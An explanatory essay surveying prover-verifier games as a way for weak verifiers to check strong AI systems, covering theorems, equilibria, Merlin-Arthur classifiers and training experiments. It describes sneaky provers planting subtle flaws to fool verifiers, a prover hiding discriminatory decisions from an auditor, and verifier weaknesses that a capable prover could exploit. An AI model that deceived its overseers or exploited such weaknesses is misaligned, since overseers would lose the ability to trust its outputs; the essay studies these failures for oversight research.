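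*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the theorem without this problem. The prover receives a random instruction to be either helpful or sneaky, then proposes solutions to problems. The theorem holds for any finite reward that is higher for solutions that fit the instruction than for those that don't, and that rises with the verifier's score among those that fit.

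### What the theorem takes for granted

The most demanding premise is that a perfect protocol exists and that the verifier can carry out its part. This is true for the colouring problems in the previous section, since a small program can check a colouring. But for programs written to meet an ordinary English request, nobody has shown that a weak verifier could follow any rule that accepts at least one argument for every good program and no argument for any bad one.

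Without such a rule, the verifier commits to whichever available rule has the lowest average loss, and that rule may be badly unsound. Suppose it has two to choose from. A cautious rule gives the correct label 90 per cent probability on every input, whatever the prover sends, for an average loss of 0.15 bits. A bold rule is perfect except on one input in a thousand, where the claim is false but a clever message persuades the verifier to give it 99 per cent probability. Its average loss is 0.0066 bits, so the verifier chooses it, although a prover can easily fool the verifier on that one input. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that equilibria and valid protocols no longer match once the best available protocol makes some errors.

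In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove another version of the theorem, in which the prover rewrites a separate model's solutions. To show that the verifier can reach zero loss, they assume a perfect classifier, a verifier that correctly labels every solution anyone could submit. This is a strange assumption for a weak verifier, because it would have to label even a bare answer correctly, and a verifier that could do that would not need the reasoning. The proof seems to require only the weaker premise in Anil and colleagues' theorem, that some rule accepts well-argued correct answers and no incorrect ones.

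The theorem also assumes that the prover's strategy is deterministic, meaning it always sends the same message for a given input. Language models choose their words partly at random, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. This difference by itself matters little, because the prover's loss on any given input is an average over the messages it might send. Its best single message therefore does at least as well as any mixture.

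The range of strategies available to the prover matters more. Kirchner and colleagues assume that the prover can use every possible mapping from problems to solutions, but they note that language models cover only some of them. Kim and Lee's proof relies on this assumption. If the verifier gave any credit to a particular wrong solution, the sneaky prover could improve its reward by submitting that solution for that problem and leaving its other answers alone, so the players could not have been in equilibrium. A neural network can't easily do this, because the adjustment that produces the deceptive solution also changes its other answers, and it may lose more reward on those than it gains. Two networks can therefore reach an equilibrium in which the verifier has a flaw that this prover does not exploit but another prover could.

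Having the prover move last gives better protection, because the prover then only has to find the best message for the input it has seen. That search can still fail, since there may be a false proof that the verifier would accept but that no practical search would find.

Finally, the players have to reach the equilibrium exactly. The proof depends on the difference between zero loss and a loss above zero, which training cannot reliably detect. If the verifier assigns a 50 per cent probability to a false claim on one input in a thousand and is perfect on the rest, its average loss is only 0.001 bits. A prover that could choose its claims might then present only false claims like that one.

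Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently when the players are neural networks, so they aim for an approximate, local one. Anil and colleagues warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. Hammond and Adam-Day address this problem by scoring the verifier on its worst input instead of its average one, which lets them prove a correspondence that holds for approximate equilibria.

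## What do more rounds and more provers add?

In the one-message game, the verifier never asks a question, and the theorem supporting the game requires a verification rule that makes no mistakes. Hammond and Adam-Day generalise the game to allow conversation between the players, multiple provers, and a verifier that can err.

Their players send messages through channels, and each player sees all the messages in the channels it belongs to and no others. A schedule determines who may speak in which channel at each step. All players see the input at the start, and play ends when one verifier, the deciding verifier, accepts or rejects. In the program example, the verifier could question one prover about the code, then use a separate channel to ask another prover to check some of the first prover's answers.

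Such a game counts as a prover-verifier game if it meets four conditions:

1. The deciding verifier's loss is lower exactly when its decision is more likely to be correct.
2. The verifiers cannot solve the problem alone. If the provers sent random messages, even the best verifiers would do far worse than the best outcome possible in the game.
3. Any prover could solve the problem if it made the decision itself.
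4. The players' interests are not fully aligned. Some change of strategies lowers a verifier's loss without lowering a prover's.

The second condition excludes a verifier that already has all the answers, which the theorem for the one-message game allowed. The first condition is too strict if taken literally, because it ranks strategies by their average accuracy, while Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocol, described below, ranks them by their performance on their worst inputs.

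### Equilibria that are not proofs

Anil and colleagues' theorem assumes that some deterministic rule labels every claim correctly when the prover cooperates. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this limits the game to problems in NP. If a verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever its random choices, then the transcript of any accepted conversation is itself a proof, which the prover could send in a single message. Interactive proofs can go beyond NP only because they allow a small chance of accepting a false claim.

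Proposition 7 says that once the verifier may err, equilibria and valid proofs no longer match in either direction. ("Valid" means, as before, that the two error rates add up to less than 1.) The counterexample has four claims, numbered 0 to 3, of which the odd ones are true. The prover sends a number and has three strategies:

| | Claim 0 (false) | Claim 1 (true) | Claim 2 (false) | Claim 3 (true) |
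|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A sends | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategy B sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy C sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The verifier can choose at random among three rules: accept messages 1 and 2, accept messages 0 and 1, or accept everything. Suppose it uses the first rule with probability 5/8, the second with probability 3/8, and never the third. It then always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts message 3. If the prover uses strategy A, the verifier always accepts both true claims. None of the prover's three strategies gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time. The error rates are therefore 0 for true claims and 5/8 for false ones, and the proof is valid.

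It is not an equilibrium, though, because the prover can switch from A to B and raise the acceptance rate of claim 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 without losing anything elsewhere. The verifier could also do slightly better by using its two rules equally often. This is not very worrying, since validity only requires the errors to be below a threshold, while an exact equilibrium requires each player to do as well as it can. Many adequate proofs will therefore fail to be equilibria.

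An equilibrium that is not a proof would be a worse problem, since training aims for equilibria. Hammond and Adam-Day's example does not establish this half of the proposition. They assume the prover replies with strategy C in equilibrium, but B is always at least as good for the prover. The two differ only on claim 3, where B sends 1, a message that all three rules accept. With this corrected, the verifier does best by using "1 and 2" and "0 and 1" equally often, which gives a valid proof with error rates 0 and 1/2.

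The proposition is still true, as a different example shows. Let claim T be true and claims F, G and H false, and let the prover have a short proof of T. The verifier can mix three rules:

- accept T if its proof arrives, and also accept G;
- accept T if its proof arrives, and also accept H;
- accept only F.

An equal mixture of the two rules that accept T gives a valid proof. The verifier always accepts T, accepts G and H half the time, and never accepts F. Suppose that T and F each come up 5 per cent of the time, and G and H 45 per cent each. The average logarithmic loss of this mixture is 0.9 bits, all of it from G and H. The verifier can reduce the loss to 0.37 bits by using "accept only F" 80 per cent of the time and each of the two rules from the original mixture 10 per cent of the time. It then handles G and H well, but it accepts the true claim T only 20 per cent of the time and the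 false claim F 80 per cent of the time. A verifier that minimises its average loss will do worse on rare claims in order to do better on common ones.

### Scoring the worst input

Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is to change the losses. In their multi-round protocol, one prover and one verifier take turns in a single channel until the verifier decides. Let *W*(true) be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and *W*(false) its highest probability of error on any false claim. The losses are:

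- Verifier's loss: *L*ᵥ = *W*(true) + *W*(false)
- Prover's loss: *L*ₚ = *W*(true) − *W*(false)

The verifier's loss is now the sum of its completeness and soundness errors, the same sum that must be below 1 for a valid proof. In the example with T, F, G and H, the valid mixture has a loss of 0 + 0.5, and the mixture with the lower average loss has 0.8 + 0.8. The worst-case loss also reverses the choice between the cautious and bold rules in the previous section. The cautious rule, which has a 10 per cent error on every input, has a loss of 0.2, and the bold rule has a loss of 0.99 because of its single bad input.

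Of the prover's false claims, only the most successful deception affects its loss, so training rewards the prover for finding the verifier's weakest point. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge the danger that a powerful system trained to mislead a weaker one might also learn to manipulate people.

By Theorem 8, for any problem that has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game. The equilibrium is approximate because an exact one would require the verifier to achieve the lowest total error available, so a system with a total of 0.3 would fail if another achieved 0.2. Each player may instead fall short of its best by some margin. The prover's margin is 1 minus the lowest total error of any valid system, or 0.8 if that lowest total is 0.2. The verifier's margin is 1 minus the lowest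 total error it can guarantee when the prover replies within its own margin.

The argument that a valid proof is an equilibrium focuses on the prover. If the prover could improve on a valid proof by the proof's full margin, the improvement would have to come from true claims that the verifier was wrongly rejecting, because soundness already limits how often any prover can get a false claim accepted. The original total error would then have been at least 1, which is the lowest possible total plus the margin, so the proof would not have been valid.

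In the other direction, suppose the verifier's errors add up to 1 or more when the prover replies nearly as well as it can. The verifier could then have reduced its loss by at least its own margin by committing to a better strategy, so the players were not at an approximate equilibrium.

With such wide margins, the theorem guarantees little about the size of the errors. The bold rule counts as valid even though its total error is 0.99. Repetition can reduce the error, as it does in classical proofs. If the verifier accepts only when all of 459 runs give a favourable result, the chance of accepting the false claim falls to about 1 per cent. This works only if the verifier makes fresh random choices in every run. A neural network that is always fooled by the same message has an error of 1 on that input, and repeating the exchange won't reduce it.

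### Two provers on the same side

In the two-prover version, both provers have the same loss, which is lower when the verifier accepts. As in the classical version, they may agree on a joint strategy, which can include a shared random signal, before the verifier questions them through separate channels.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium is too weak a test here because it only rules out gains from one player changing strategy alone. Suppose the verifier asks both provers whether a claim is true and accepts if both say yes. If both provers answer "no" to every false claim, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium between the provers. The verifier seems to reject every false claim, but the provers could get all of them accepted by both switching to "yes".

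Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use a correlated equilibrium, in which the provers choose their strategies jointly. The pair then acts as a single player, except that neither prover can hear what the other says. With this change, the proof of Theorem 8 carries over almost unchanged, and Theorem 11 states the same correspondence for valid two-prover proofs.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Provers can also work against each other. In debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues in 2018, two provers argue for opposing answers before the verifier. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses opposing provers that do not interact with each other.

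The aim is to explain a classifier's decisions by showing which part of the input each one rests on. The verifier, Arthur, sees only one feature of the input, such as a patch of an image, and either names a class or answers "Don't know". The feature comes from one of two provers, and Arthur isn't told which. Merlin picks features to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana picks features to lead him to a wrong one. Completeness is how often Arthur names the correct class when given Merlin's features, and soundness is how often he avoids naming a wrong class when given Morgana's.

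Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could cheat. Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, and every image contains both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would classify every image correctly, but the patches would not show what distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana can exploit this arrangement by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin has to send something that only boats or only islands have.

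High completeness and soundness don't guarantee informative features. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 images. One class has six images that each show a different fish, and one image of six fruits. The other has six images that each show a different fruit, and one image of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which works for 12 of the 14 images. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two images with six objects. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so seeing it gives no information about the class.

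Their Theorem 2.7 deals with such cases by setting some data aside. If Arthur has a strategy that fails on at most a fraction ε of the data, even against the best possible Morgana, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on a set containing at least 1 − ε of the data. In the example, this set is the 12 images with a single object.

Theorem 2.11 covers the whole dataset and allows all three players to be imperfect. It gives a lower bound on precision, the chance that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class. If the classes are equally common, the bound is

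precision ≥ 1 − *c* − *ks*/(1 − *c* + *ks*), with *k* = κ/α.

Here *c* and *s* are the completeness and soundness errors. The factor κ measures how much more some features cluster in one class than in the other, and is 6 in the fish example. The factor α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on inputs where she could use one of his persuasive features. With both errors at 1 per cent and both factors at 1, precision is at least 98 per cent. If Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, the bound falls to 90 per cent. If κ is 100 and α is 1, it falls to 49 per cent, which is useless for two classes.

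Using α improves on the one-message theorem because Morgana only has to be roughly as capable as Merlin, not the best possible adversary. But some of the uncertainty now lies in κ, which is hard to calculate for real data. Wäldchen and colleagues assume κ is modest and say they can't currently confirm this for a given dataset.

They tested whether the players could hide discrimination. They trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, after removing marital status and relationship, which Merlin could have used to convey a person's sex. Merlin could send one feature and was penalised for sending "sex". When training put no weight on soundness, Merlin hid the discrimination by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When they required soundness of at least 90 per cent, Merlin went back to sending "sex". A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45 per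 cent, close to chance. An auditor who relied on the method would need a Morgana as capable as the company's Merlin.

### Proofs that give nothing else away

The remaining extension, zero-knowledge, protects the prover. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Theorists define this precisely using a simulator, a program as weak as the verifier that is meant to produce realistic transcripts without talking to the prover. If it succeeds, the verifier could have written the conversation itself, so it has gained nothing else from it.

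In the graph protocol, a simulator can easily imitate a conversation with an honest verifier by flipping the coin, scrambling the chosen graph, and recording the result of the flip as the prover's answer. But a dishonest verifier could send a graph it got elsewhere and learn which of the two original graphs that graph matches. The definition therefore covers every verifier, including dishonest ones.

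Hammond and Adam-Day turn this into a game by adding two players to the multi-round protocol. A dishonest verifier tries to hold conversations with the prover that the simulator can't imitate, and the simulator tries to imitate them. Their losses depend on the statistical distance between real and simulated transcripts on the input where it is largest. If this distance is 0.1, an observer given one transcript, equally likely to be real or simulated, could correctly identify which it was at most 55 per cent of the time. The prover also tries to keep the distance small, but only as a second priority. Otherwise it could avoid revealing anything by sending the same message every time, but that message wouldn't prove anything.

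By Theorem 12, if a zero-knowledge proof exists, then an approximate equilibrium of this game is a zero-knowledge proof, provided that the honest verifier commits first and the prover second. Unlike Theorem 8, Theorem 12 doesn't include the converse. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that such proofs could stop users from copying a model by querying it, or stop AI systems from passing private information or dangerous abilities to each other. Zero knowledge would be a drawback for someone who wants to understand why a program works.

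### Complexity classes and training

Hammond and Adam-Day compare seven protocols by the class of problems that ideal players could solve using each one. *T* stands for any number of rounds, and two rounds means one message followed by the verifier's decision.

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message (Anil and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, opposed | 1 | 2 | MA |
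| Debate | 2, opposed | 1 | *T* | PSPACE |
| Multi-round | 1 | 1 | *T* | PSPACE |
| Multi-round, two provers | 2, same side | 1 | *T* | NEXP |
| Zero-knowledge | 1 | 3 | *T* | PSPACE |
| Zero-knowledge, two provers | 2, same side | 3 | *T* | NEXP |

MA is the randomised version of NP. The number of provers alone doesn't determine the complexity class, since two-prover protocols appear at MA, PSPACE and NEXP. Zero knowledge doesn't widen the range of problems the verifier can check.

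The entry for the multi-round protocol follows from Theorem 8 and Shamir's theorem, but the entry for Merlin-Arthur classifiers is closer to an analogy, because Wäldchen and colleagues' theorems concern how informative the features are, not which problems the players can solve.

All the classes assume that the prover can run any program for any length of time, that the verifier can run any randomised polynomial-time program, and that both have reached equilibrium. Under those assumptions, extra rounds or an extra allied prover can never hurt, because the verifier can ignore them. But they can hurt players that have to learn, because there are more strategies to search through. To benefit fully from two provers, a learned verifier might have to discover something like Babai and colleagues' test for low-degree polynomials, and no theorem guarantees that training would find it.

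In a conference presentation of the work, Hammond and Adam-Day said that these equilibria are hard to reach because they are Stackelberg equilibria over worst-case losses. Finding the worst case requires searching all the inputs, not only those in a dataset. Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium requires each update to the verifier to account for how the prover will respond. The standard calculation uses the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives of the prover's loss. Even for a small prover with a million parameters, this matrix has 10¹² entries.

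Some approximations take less computation, such as updating the prover much faster than the verifier so that the prover stays close to its best reply. Under suitable conditions, this converges to a local equilibrium, where neither player can improve by moving to a nearby strategy. But a local equilibrium gives no guarantee about provers whose strategies are far from the one in training.

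## Do neural networks find these protocols in training?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the network's loss. When two networks learn from each other this way, each step treats the other network as fixed. That suits a search for a Nash equilibrium, but a search for a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium must also account for how the prover will respond to changes in the verifier.

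### Anticipating the prover

A version of the walk-through example where each player chooses one number shows the difference. Let *v* be the effort the verifier puts into studying messages and *p* the effort the prover puts into writing them. Suppose the prover's loss is (*p* − *v*)², so it does best by matching the verifier's effort. The verifier's loss is (1 − *p*)² + *v*²/4, which is lowest when the prover writes careful messages (*p* = 1) and the verifier puts no effort into studying them (*v* = 0).

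If the verifier treats *p* as fixed, it can reduce its loss only by lowering *v*. The prover lowers *p* to match, and both values end at zero, where the verifier's loss is 1. If the verifier instead anticipates that *p* will come to equal *v*, it minimises (1 − *v*)² + *v*²/4 by choosing *v* = 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.2.

Training the prover faster than the verifier doesn't solve this by itself. A fast prover keeps *p* close to *v*, but the verifier still calculates its gradient as though *p* were fixed, so it still lowers *v*. Its gradient needs a correction for the prover's reply:

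corrected gradient = ∂*L*ᵥ/∂*v* − (∂²*L*ₚ/∂*p*∂*v*) × (∂²*L*ₚ/∂*p*²)⁻¹ × ∂*L*ᵥ/∂*p*

The first two factors of the correction, with the minus sign, give the rate at which the prover's best reply changes with *v*. In the example this is −(−2)/2 = 1, because the prover's best reply is to match the verifier. The last factor is the rate at which the verifier's loss changes with *p*. At *v* = *p* = 0 the ordinary gradient is 0 and the corrected one is −2, so the verifier raises its effort.

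Hammond and Adam-Day rely on a result that Fiez and colleagues proved in 2020. If the verifier uses the corrected gradient, and its learning rate becomes negligible compared with the prover's, the players will probably converge to the neighbourhood of a local Stackelberg equilibrium. (The update printed in their paper lacks a pair of brackets, and read literally it gives the correction the wrong sign.)

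For neural networks, ∂²*L*ₚ/∂*p*² becomes the huge matrix from the previous section, and working with its inverse is impractical for a large prover. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) needs less computation because it replaces the inverse with the prover's learning rate, which amounts to predicting one step of the prover's learning instead of its full reply. With a learning rate of 0.1, the verifier in the example would predict that *p* rises by only 0.2 for each unit of *v*. It would settle at *v* = 0.44 with a loss of 0.36, which is better than 1 but still well above the lowest achievable loss.

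Another method, LookAhead, predicts the prover's next step but ignores the verifier's influence on that step, so in this example it ends at zero again. LOLA can fail to converge, but Hammond and Adam-Day point to a mixture of LOLA and LookAhead that converges near stable points if all the players use it.

### A message that nobody can fake

Anil and colleagues didn't use these corrections because they were looking for Nash equilibria. Their first task is a larger version of the toy problem with a working and a broken program. The input is a single bit, and the prover argues that it is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message, one of 16 tokens. The prover can't send token 1 if the input is 0, or token 0 if the input is 1. It can send the other 14 tokens in either case, so they don't prove what the input is. Engineers call this a binary erasure channel.

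For this task, Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the right protocol if the prover starts by sending every permitted token some of the time and the verifier learns much faster than the prover. At first an ambiguous token is equally likely to come from either input, so the verifier gives a 50 per cent probability that the input is 1. It gives nearly 100 per cent when it sees token 1, so the prover shifts towards that token whenever the input is 1. When the input is 0, the prover shifts from token 0 to the ambiguous tokens. Once the prover sends token 1 for half of the inputs that are 1, and has stopped sending token 0, only a third of ambiguous tokens come from a 1. When it sends token 1 for nine-tenths of those inputs, the share falls to 9 per cent, so the absence of token 1, which serves as the proof, is strong evidence that the input is 0.

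This result needs a fast verifier, whereas the method for Stackelberg equilibria needs a fast prover. It also needs a prover whose updates ignore how the verifier will adapt. In a companion theorem, the losses are the same and the verifier again adapts at once, but the prover's gradient takes that adaptation into account. The prover then converges to sending only ambiguous tokens, the "flood-the-zone" failure described earlier. It is safe to assume that a small network following its gradient won't anticipate what the verifier will learn from its messages, but less safe to assume this of a prover capable enough to work out how its overseer learns.

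In the experiment, the prover and verifier were small networks, and Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for each prover update. The verifier learned the right rule after about 400 iterations.

High accuracy in training would not have been enough to establish that the networks had found such a protocol. The verifier might have learned to spot some accidental difference between the prover's messages for true and false claims, which another prover could avoid. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover against it for another 500 steps, and they used a powerful optimiser to adjust individual messages until the verifier was as close to accepting as possible. These attacks correspond to the two orders of play in which the verifier commits first. In the first attack the prover commits before it sees the input, and in the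 second it commits afterwards.

The frozen verifier accepted every true claim and rejected every false one under both attacks. For comparison, they trained another verifier beside a cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer. It also accepted every true claim, but under attack it accepted every false one too. (Anil and colleagues label these figures "precision" in their tables and "specificity", the share of false claims rejected, in the captions. They must be specificity, because a verifier that accepts all true claims can't have a precision of zero.)

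Training continued until the verifier reached a perfect score, so the result shows that training can find a sound protocol for this task, but is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

### Pointing at part of an image

The second task, FindThePlus, uses 10 × 10 images in which each pixel is red or blue. Every image contains one plus sign, three pixels across, and the prover claims that the plus is blue. The prover sees the whole image and sends the verifier a list of 32 numbers. The verifier uses these numbers to position four windows on the image, each about half the image's width, and a linear classifier judges the claim from what the windows show. Four such windows could cover most of the image, so the verifier's main weakness seems to be the classifier. It only adds up weighted pixels, so it can recognise a plus reliably only at a fixed place in a window.

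Anil and colleagues did not specify what the 32 numbers should mean, but the networks found a short proof that even this simple verifier could check. After training, when there was a blue plus, one window consistently showed it in the same position, so the prover must have been sending its coordinates. If the plus was red, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

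The verifier rejected every false claim from the further-trained prover and 99 per cent of false claims with directly optimised messages. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover again accepted all the false claims.

Anil and colleagues aided this training in two ways. They first trained the prover briefly to solve the task itself, until it was right about 80 per cent of the time. Its early messages then carried some information about the answer, so the verifier was less likely to learn to ignore them. Training the prover to completion at this stage made the results worse. They also gave the prover more updates, up to 15 for each verifier update, whenever the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75 per cent for 20 steps. The two networks were therefore updated equally often at first, and the prover could later be updated more often, as the Stackelberg method recommends.

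The published figures are the best of four runs. Because the verifier's performance fluctuated during training, each run's figures come from the point where it resisted attack best. A developer could choose a verifier in the same way. But the 99 per cent figure was measured against the same attack used to make that choice, and a different attack might be more effective.

### Questions about small graphs

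Hammond and Adam-Day tested whether networks could also learn to exchange messages back and forth. In their first experiment, the claim is that two graphs are isomorphic, whereas in the classic graph protocol the claim is that they are not. They generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points, half of the pairs isomorphic, and kept a fifth for testing.

This task made it possible to control the verifier's ability. In each layer, a graph neural network updates its description of each point using the descriptions of that point's neighbours. The Weisfeiler-Leman test, a standard method for telling graphs apart, does much the same in rounds. Its first round counts each point's neighbours, which is enough to separate the chain 1–2–3–4, with counts of 1, 2, 2 and 1, from the star, with counts of 3, 1, 1 and 1. Other pairs need more rounds. The verifier's graph network had two layers and the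 prover's had five. The data included pairs that need more than two rounds, which limited how accurate the verifier could become on its own.

Hammond and Adam-Day trained each player separately with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and repeated the experiment ten times. In the multi-round protocol, the verifier's classification became nearly perfect. The one-message protocol, debate and the two-prover protocol brought no improvement.

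They attribute the success to a simple strategy in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other. If the prover can supply a similar point, the graphs are probably isomorphic. A verifier that can't ask questions can't use this strategy, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. However, the experiment put the one-message protocol at a disadvantage by only letting a message name a pair of points. A single message giving the complete renaming would have been enough to prove the graphs isomorphic.

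In experiments that varied the verifier's size, large verifiers could solve the task alone. The prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to do that but strong enough to learn to use the prover's answers. Success also required many labelled examples, as accuracy jumped only when the dataset reached 10,000 pairs.

Hammond and Adam-Day also used the same task for a small test of zero knowledge. When they gave the prover a stronger incentive to reveal nothing extra, its conversations tended to become easier for the simulator to imitate.

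### Arguments about programs

Their second experiment again uses programs with planted bugs. The dataset has 4,877 coding challenges, each with one working and one buggy solution, with a tenth held out for testing. The provers were copies of GPT-4o and the verifiers were copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024 that have since been surpassed by much stronger ones. GPT-4o-mini also planted the bugs, so the test contains only bugs that the verifier's own model could produce, and none that a stronger prover might have hidden in its own code.

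In the multi-round protocol, Hammond and Adam-Day instructed the prover to argue for acceptance whether or not the program worked, and told the verifier that there was a 50 per cent chance of a subtle bug. Messages could be up to 150 words long. They trained both players by expert iteration. In each of eight training rounds, the players held conversations about a tenth of the data, and each player kept the ones that earned it a reward, which for the verifier were those that ended in a correct verdict. Hammond and Adam-Day then fine-tuned the original models on all the conversations kept so far.

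Every protocol was somewhat more accurate on the test programs than a verifier trained alone. The multi-round protocols with one and two provers gained the most, "around 11%". Hammond and Adam-Day don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement. If the lone verifier were right 60 per cent of the time, a gain of 11 percentage points would give 71 per cent, and a relative gain of 11 per cent would give about 67 per cent.

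The lone verifier was also at a disadvantage, because it rejected too many programs and expert iteration made this worse. Suppose half of the programs work, and a verifier accepts 20 per cent of the working ones and rejects 90 per cent of the broken ones. If it learns only from its correct verdicts, just 18 per cent of its examples are acceptances, so the next version will be even more likely to reject programs.

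Debate collapsed in the same way. Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that having one debater argue for rejection added to the bias, because alleging a single bug is easier than defending every line.

The remedy was to replace the verifier's verdict with the correct one in some training conversations, starting with 80 per cent and falling steadily to none. This greatly reduced the collapse. It also made the lone verifier much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little, rising for some and falling for others. The protocols' advantage must therefore have shrunk, and the gain of 11 per cent partly reflects a poorly trained baseline.

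Hammond and Adam-Day also estimated worst-case performance by running ten conversations about each test program and counting how often the verifier was wrong in all ten. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the two-prover protocol did best. The remedy for the collapse improved every protocol, especially debate.

This measure favours inconsistent verifiers. A verifier that guessed by tossing a coin would be wrong ten times out of ten on only about one program in a thousand. In training, the lone verifier became consistent, always right about some programs and always wrong about others, whereas most verifiers that exchanged messages with provers stayed about as variable as before. Some of their advantage may come from that variability. The theory's standard is also much stricter, since a proof is not valid if the verifier is certain to err on even one program.

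The players probably did not find anything like a proof protocol. Even before training, the verifier was more accurate at every level of difficulty when it could question a prover, so some of the benefit came from abilities the models already had. In one published conversation from after training, the verifier asks how a program handles ties, negative numbers and an input with a single element. The prover replies with general assurances that it could also have given for a broken program, and the verifier accepts. The verifier never asks for the program's output on a small input, which it could have checked by tracing the code.

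The training also did not follow the theory closely. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that their graph experiment did not use the more advanced methods for worst-case losses and Stackelberg equilibria, and that their code experiment did not use reinforcement learning. The theorem linking equilibria to valid proofs therefore does not guarantee anything about the networks they trained. When they presented the work in April 2025, they said that much work remained on training algorithms, and listed new algorithms and the effects of scale among their next steps.

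### Later attempts

No one appears to have published a repeat of the code experiment with newer models, but related work has continued. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends Merlin-Arthur classifiers to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two large collections of photographs. A separate model first turns each image into a list of concepts, and Merlin and Morgana choose which of these Arthur sees. Both provers have a learning rate five times Arthur's, so here the provers learn faster, as the theory recommends. However, the convergence result doesn't cover a fixed ratio, because it requires the ratio to grow without limit.

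A fast learning rate doesn't help if the prover can't find an attack. Kim and Lee reproduced the language-model training of Kirchner and colleagues, but made some changes because progress was too slow. For example, they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. Even so, in the fourth round the sneaky prover failed for eight epochs (passes through the training data) to match the helpful prover's score from the verifier, and they stopped training. This could mean that the verifier had become sound or that the sneaky prover had stopped learning. Telling these apart would require a fresh attack on the frozen verifier, like the ones Anil and colleagues used.

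Proving can be hard to learn even when the verifier follows fixed, human-written rules. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), a small language model learned to calculate greatest common divisors and prove its answers to such a verifier. With the simpler of two training methods, 98.8 per cent of its answers were correct, but it convinced the verifier only 60.3 per cent of the time. In a full prover-verifier game, the prover would have to learn to prove its answers while the verifier's rules were still changing.

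The verifier's own ability matters with newer models too. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate improved the judge's accuracy on code and logic problems only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. It helped Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge paired with Opus 4.6, for example, and Gemini 3 Flash as a judge paired with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the judges that didn't benefit summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it, while others could already classify answers as well as the critic. Similarly, in the graph experiment, the verifiers that gained most were those that could use the prover's help but couldn't manage without it.

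## Does training against a small verifier make a language model's solutions easier to check?

In the experiments described so far, only the verifier had to follow the prover's arguments. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether training a language model to convince a small verifier also makes its solutions easier for people to check. They used grade-school maths problems, which take a few lines of arithmetic, and measured legibility by how accurately and quickly people could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

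The researchers first trained a model for correctness alone. A program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known one. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's. The decline was largest for questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

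Newer models may have a similar problem. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models, on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school admission questions. It then gave weaker models increasingly long openings of each piece and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The leading open models did relatively poorly at helping weaker ones. The test measures how useful the reasoning is to a weaker model, but not whether that model would notice a mistake in it.

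### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner and colleagues tried to remedy this with the game described earlier, which has helpful and sneaky roles. One language model plays both roles, and it is rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in the helpful role and of incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The prompt sets the role, and the sneaky prompt includes an instruction to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid for the user. The verifier is a smaller model that reads a problem and a proposed solution, then scores the solution.

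The problems came from a public dataset, plus 100,000 that ChatGPT generated. Kirchner and colleagues gave half the problems to the verifier and the other half to the prover, so memorising the answers to its own problems would not help the verifier score the prover's solutions. Training then went in rounds of two steps each.

1. The verifier starts again from its initial weights and learns from labelled solutions, half of them correct. These come from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
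2. The prover also starts again from its initial weights. It uses reinforcement learning to improve its reward, which depends on the new verifier's scores and on whether its answers fit its role.

Only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier changes between rounds. Each new verifier is trained on solutions that fooled earlier ones, so the next sneaky prover has to find new ways to fool it.

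The verifier learns by comparing two solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. If *V* is the score, its loss on the pair is

loss = −log σ(*V*(correct) − *V*(incorrect)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

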